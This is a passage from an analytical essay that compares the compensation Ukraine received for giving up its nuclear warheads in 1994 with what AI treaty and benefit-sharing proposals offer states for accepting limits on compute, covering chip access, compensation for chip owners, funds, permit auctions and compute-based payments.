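Kravchuk, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin settled most of the terms in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) and its annex. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The other warheads and the fuel owed in return would follow. To start the exchange, the United States gave Russia a $60 million advance on uranium it had already agreed to buy.

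In private letters, President Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date that parliament might have thought too soon, and President Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical weapons. Yeltsin wanted to keep his promise quiet in case other former Soviet republics asked for the same. In February the two governments agreed that Russia would cancel $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debt, most of it for natural gas.

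| What Ukraine wanted | What it received |
|---|---|
| Value of the uranium in strategic warheads | Reactor fuel from Russia |
| Value of the uranium in tactical weapons | $400–520 million of debt relief from Russia |
| Cost of destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million in American aid |
| Control over the dismantling | Ukrainian monitors at the Russian site |
| Security guarantees | Assurances, with no duty to defend Ukraine |

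The American share grew after the signing. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) lists a commitment of $177 million for disarmament and an intention to add $175 million. *Ukraine once gave up 5,000 nukes* (Smith and Talmazan, 2018) puts Washington's payment at half a billion dollars. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported that Ukraine could hope for $1 billion from the uranium.

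These amounts total about $2 billion, or some $450,000 per weapon. The debt relief was probably worth less than its face value, because Ukraine's economy was collapsing and Russia had little prospect of collecting. UNIAN reported that Kravchuk later valued everything Ukraine had given up at about $250 billion, 125 times as much.

Most of the price covered items an accountant could check, such as the uranium content of a warhead or the cost of blowing up a silo. The Multilateral Fund would have recognised similar items in a chemical plant. The payers also avoided giving Ukraine much cash. Ukraine couldn't spend reactor fuel on tanks, although receiving it freed some of the money Ukraine would otherwise have spent on fuel.

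Ukraine and Russia dealt with mistrust by exchanging warheads and fuel in monthly batches, so that neither side ever delivered much more than the other. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the last shipments, but the two governments resolved it, and the final trains departed on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

### Assurances instead of guarantees

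The security promises could not be exchanged in batches. Clinton, Yeltsin, British prime minister John Major and Kuchma, who had become Ukraine's president that summer, signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. In it, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about any of the promises.

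American officials had designed the text to contain no new obligations. They had refused a treaty on security guarantees that Ukraine proposed in 1993. They used the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment they gave their NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian have only one word for both, so before the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, American negotiators read out for the record that the word meant "assurance". The Ukrainian delegation confirmed that it understood.

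While warheads remained in Ukraine, it could respond to a broken promise by stopping the trains that carried them to Russia. Ukraine lost this leverage when the last warheads left in May 1996, but Russia's promise to respect the border, which Ukraine had received in exchange, had to last much longer.

### Two readings after 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's nuclear disarmament* reports that many people have since asked whether giving up the weapons was a fatal mistake. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) blames Moscow for breaking its promises and the other signatories for doing too little to stop it. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* dismisses the security assurances as "nice words that lacked real teeth". On this reading, Ukraine received a fair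 price for its uranium but almost nothing for giving up its ability to deter an invasion.

The other reading is that Ukraine had little deterrence to sell. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses the evidence in a book by the historian Mariana Budjeryn, who concludes that Russia controlled launches. Kravchuk asked specialists for a button that would at least let him block a launch, and they could not make one. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats at the time that a launch needed orders from both presidents. On either account, Ukraine could not have fired the missiles alone. American officials thought it might have gained that ability with some technical work, but Russia had already removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

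Keeping the weapons would also have required new industries. Ukraine's Academy of Sciences estimated that a domestic nuclear fuel cycle would cost $3 billion, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) argues that Ukraine bargained hard and did well, exchanging decaying warheads for a decade of reactor fuel, debt relief and international standing. Pifer adds that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have lost its partnership with the United States, much of its Western aid and its early ties with NATO. The $2 billion excludes these benefits, although they may have mattered more to Kyiv than the uranium.

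The technical doubts are convincing for the early 1990s. They are less convincing about what Ukraine could have built by 2014, since it had missile factories and nuclear engineers, and twenty years to work with them. But Russia and the United States would probably have interfered.

Expectations in 1994 also kept the price low. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv of a major Russian war, and Pifer believes the outcome could have been different if there had been. A rough calculation shows how much the odds matter. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion. Suppose a negotiator in 1994 had foreseen a 1% chance of a war that destructive in 2022, and had been sure that nuclear weapons would prevent it. At a 5% discount rate, giving up the weapons would have cost Ukraine about $1.3 billion in expected damage, less than the whole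 package was worth. At a 10% chance, the figure would have been about $13 billion, excluding deaths.

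## What AI treaty and benefit-sharing proposals offer in return for limits

Published drafts of AI treaties mostly offer states permission to keep buying and using chips in return for accepting a limit. These terms are much vaguer than those Ukraine received for giving up its nuclear warheads. Ukraine knew how many tons of reactor fuel it would get for the first 200.

### Access to chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes no payments to states and no rule for calculating them. A country that joined could keep its AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. It might also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. Reluctant countries could face economic sanctions, and members could use force as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

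*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) also makes access to chips the main incentive. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. The agency would also promote research and benefit-sharing. A refusal to sell would be hard to get around because many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

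*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of large training runs and let a network of government safety institutes pause them. The paper treats incentives as one of five processes that affect whether an agreement can work, but its treaty outline includes no payment. Several earlier proposals it reviews would reserve the largest permitted training runs for a joint international laboratory. Membership in such a laboratory could partly compensate a state for stopping its own work, if the members shared the results.

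Whether access to chips counts as compensation depends on the baseline. Most countries can already buy chips, so a promise to let them continue gives them nothing new. The promise has value only because members would cut off countries that stayed out, which makes it more like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans than its Multilateral Fund.

China is different because American export controls already restrict its purchases. If a treaty let Chinese companies buy B300s at about $100,000 each instead of the grey-market price of $375,000, they would save $2.75 billion on 10,000 chips. American negotiators could present this as a large concession, but Chinese negotiators would probably reply that the United States was offering to remove a cost it had imposed.

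The draft by Scher and colleagues limits even this benefit, because its governing council could cap the world's yearly chip production. The council's members, initially the United States and China, would also pay the coalition's running costs, whereas China has only ever received money from the Multilateral Fund.

### Compensation for chip owners

Compensation in the draft goes to chip owners inside each country. Governments could buy the chips, or move them to monitored buildings and let their owners keep using them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them in secret.

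Scher and colleagues expect these programmes to be most useful for collecting clusters of roughly 16 to 100 H100s. A small company might therefore sell its chips to the government, while the largest data centres would stay in private hands under inspection. The biggest owners would lose their training business, and no payment is specified for that loss.

The draft suggests that the US government could take over chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Courts usually set the payment at market value and leave out lost profits. If a year-old B300 would sell for $50,000, its owner would get roughly that amount, even if the chip could have earned much more. An owner who kept the chip but could no longer train large models on it might get nothing, because courts often allow governments to restrict the use of property without paying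 compensation.

This is the closest the draft comes to a pricing rule, and it applies only between a government and its own citizens. The United States would have no right to reimbursement from other members for what it paid American owners. A poorer country would have to compensate owners there from its own budget or leave them with the loss.

### Why leading states might share

Researchers who study "benefit sharing" start from what AI will produce rather than from what a treaty would forbid. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They sort the options by what a country would receive:

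| What a country receives | Examples |
|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, training for engineers, data, information about training methods |
| Access to AI systems | Subsidised subscriptions, cheaper access for software developers, models that anyone can download |
| Money | Cash transfers, company shares, grants from a global fund |

Some people support benefit-sharing to reduce poverty or make poorer countries less dependent on foreign technology. Dennis and colleagues argue that it could also serve the interests of the leading states, which they identified in January 2025 as mainly the United States and China. A leading state could make benefits conditional on safety rules, or use them to win allies and customers. It could also protect itself by giving other countries AI tools to defend their computer networks or detect epidemics, since cyberattacks and diseases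 cross borders.

The leader in a race to build a powerful AI system could also pay a follower to drop out. Suppose the winner gains 500. The follower has a 10% chance of winning and must spend 20 to compete, so it expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30. The leader expects 450, but would be sure of 500 if the follower dropped out. Any payment between 30 and 50 leaves both better off.

Paying the follower in technology, however, can raise the amount it wants for staying out. If the leader shares technology that raises the follower's chance to 20%, the follower now expects 100 − 20 = 80 from competing, so it will want at least 80 to stay out. Dennis and colleagues cite research with a similar warning, that sharing technology can draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

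They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might share even with rivals, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friendly countries. Such sharing would also come late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching that position.

### Funds for building AI capacity

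In 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a global fund supported by leading AI companies and states, which would give grants for development projects and digital infrastructure.

The public money committed so far is small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to help developing countries build skills and use AI. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation are backing an £80 million (about $100 million) programme for Africa. These two commitments together would barely cover the low estimate of $187 million for retiring 10,000 chips. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology. Private projects can be larger. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42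 have announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya.

All of this money is meant to increase what the recipient can do with AI. A capacity fund might pay Kenya to open a data centre, for example, whereas the Multilateral Fund paid China to close chemical plants. The two aims can conflict under a compute treaty. A country well below its quota could spend a capacity grant on chips, but a country already at its quota could not, and the grant would not replace the chips that country had given up.

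Other proposals link the money to the success of AI. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Under another plan, a public body or a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

Neither would be a dependable source of compensation for a compute limit. Profits large enough to trigger the Windfall Clause would probably come from the systems the treaty was meant to prevent, so a successful treaty might leave the fund empty. A strict limit could also reduce the value of AI companies' shares just as states began to claim compensation.

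### Auctioned permits

An article published by the World Economic Forum suggests auctioning permits to use compute as another source of money. Owners who kept running their chips would then pay for those who stopped.

If the state retires 10,000 of its 50,000 chips, it gives up about $444 million a year after running costs, at late-2026 rents. Owners of the other 40,000 chips could cover the whole amount by paying $11,100 a year per chip for a permit. Each of those chips earns about $44,400 a year after running costs, so most owners could afford the permit, but they would object to paying for permission to use chips they had already bought.

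An auction would also solve part of the forecasting problem, because the price of a permit and the income lost on a retired chip both depend on rents. If compute became scarce, the fund would owe more but also collect more, and both amounts would drop if rents fell.

The Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received 2% of the carbon credits issued to most projects under the Clean Development Mechanism. Its income shrank when the price of credits collapsed after 2011, but the cost of adapting to climate change did not fall with that price. A compute fund that used auction money for a fixed promise, such as building data centres in poor countries, could likewise run short if auction revenue fell.

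The largest auctions would take place in the countries with the most chips, whose parliaments would have to send the proceeds abroad. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

### China, India and the United Arab Emirates

A fund also needs a rule for who may receive its money. The Montreal Protocol used consumption per head, and the equivalent for AI would be chips per head. Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips works out to about 2.5 for every 1,000 people in the world. With that average as the limit, a country would qualify if its share of the chips was smaller than its share of the world's population.

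China, with 1.4 billion people, could have almost 3.5 million chips and still qualify. India could have slightly more. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), with about 11 million people, would reach the limit at roughly 27,000. A single data centre with 100,000 chips would put the UAE at almost four times the world average per person.

Counting China's chips would be difficult, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. A country near the limit would have a reason to leave such chips out of its declaration. Once it had qualified, it would have a reason to declare more chips, because a larger stock would support a larger claim. Using the same declaration for both purposes would discourage some false reporting, because understating the stock would reduce the country's claim and overstating it could keep the country from qualifying.

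Other tests would produce different lists. Dennis and colleagues focus on low- and middle-income countries, which in 2023 meant a national income of $14,005 per person or less. China was just under that line. Their list of places where companies were developing or pursuing the most advanced AI includes China and the UAE but not India.

| Test | China | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2.5 chips per 1,000 people | Depends on undeclared chips | Yes | No, with one 100,000-chip data centre |
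| Income of $14,005 a head or less in 2023 | Yes, narrowly | Yes | No |
| On the January 2025 list of countries pursuing frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |

India most resembles the countries the Multilateral Fund was designed to help. It is poor and has few chips for its size, and its use of them is likely to grow, as its use of refrigerators was likely to in 1990. But if its quota were well above its current stock, India would receive nothing for years under a strict compliance test.

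India would do better if the treaty divided the world's chips by population, because it would receive about 18% of all quotas and could lease out those it did not need. Leasing a million unused quotas at $1,000 a year each would bring in $1 billion a year, without requiring a fund or a forecast of lost profit. Dennis and colleagues raise the question of allocating AI resources per head but do not answer it. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it has about 4% of the world's people and would receive quotas for only about 800,000 chips.

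China's restraint matters far more to the United States than India's does, but Congress would be least willing to pay China. Cash could help finance China's army, and free chips would undercut the export controls. If the United States and China made equal cuts, neither would owe the other anything for lost military power, and lifting some export controls could make up for part of China's economic loss.

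The UAE doesn't need money, and a fund based on national income might ask it to contribute. But it could lose a great deal per person if it had planned to sell computing services abroad. The Multilateral Fund's deductions for foreign ownership and exports would greatly reduce its payment, so it might value a guaranteed supply of chips up to its quota more than any payment it could get, particularly since the US can block its chip imports.

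Allocating money by need thus favors different countries than allocating it by influence over the outcome. One fund could do both only with separate budgets, because a country like India would otherwise compete for money with states whose cooperation was more urgent.

### Compute and models instead of cash

Compensation in computing time would avoid some of the arguments over price. Retiring 10,000 chips that customers rent 80% of the time removes about 70 million chip-hours a year. The party that owes compensation could supply the same number of hours from its own data centres. At $7.19 an hour they would be worth about $504 million, but neither side would have to predict that figure. If rents fell by 35%, the hours would be worth $328 million, but the recipient could still do the same work with them.

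Sharing compute would suit a treaty that limits training, because the supplier could refuse forbidden jobs. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' work to check that nobody was using shared compute to train dangerous models. Under a limit on total compute, however, the shared compute would have to come out of somebody else's quota.

Access to models can replace lost use too, but its value is easy to exaggerate. At a list price of $20 a month, ten million free subscriptions would count as $2.4 billion a year. The company would lose much less, since few recipients would have paid. In January 2025 such a subscription cost at least a fifth of an average person's income in a low-income country. A subscription would also be worth little to the third or so of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

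Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to goods of the same value because they can spend it on whatever they need most. Payers may prefer to give goods, such as subscriptions, because cash is easier to spend on weapons.

The main drawback for the recipient is dependence on the supplier. If the recipient dismantles its own data centres and the supplier then stops the service, it may be worse off than if it had never received help. It cannot store computing time the way Ukraine could store its reactor fuel. Owning the hardware might not protect it either, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow devices that let its governing council switch off chips remotely.

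| Form of payment | Can the supplier cut it off? | Main risk for the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only future instalments | The recipient buys weapons |
| Computing time | Yes, immediately | The recipient trains a forbidden model |
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Users misuse the model |
| A downloadable model | No | Nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous |

A downloadable model gives the recipient the most independence but poses the greatest risk to everyone else. It would also become outdated, so the recipient would need the supplier again if the treaty later allowed better models.

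The recipient could ask the supplier to deposit a year's rent, $504 million in the example, with a third party that would release the money if the service stopped. The deposit would protect the recipient against a single unreliable supplier. It would help much less if all the members cut off the recipient together, because nobody would sell it computing time.
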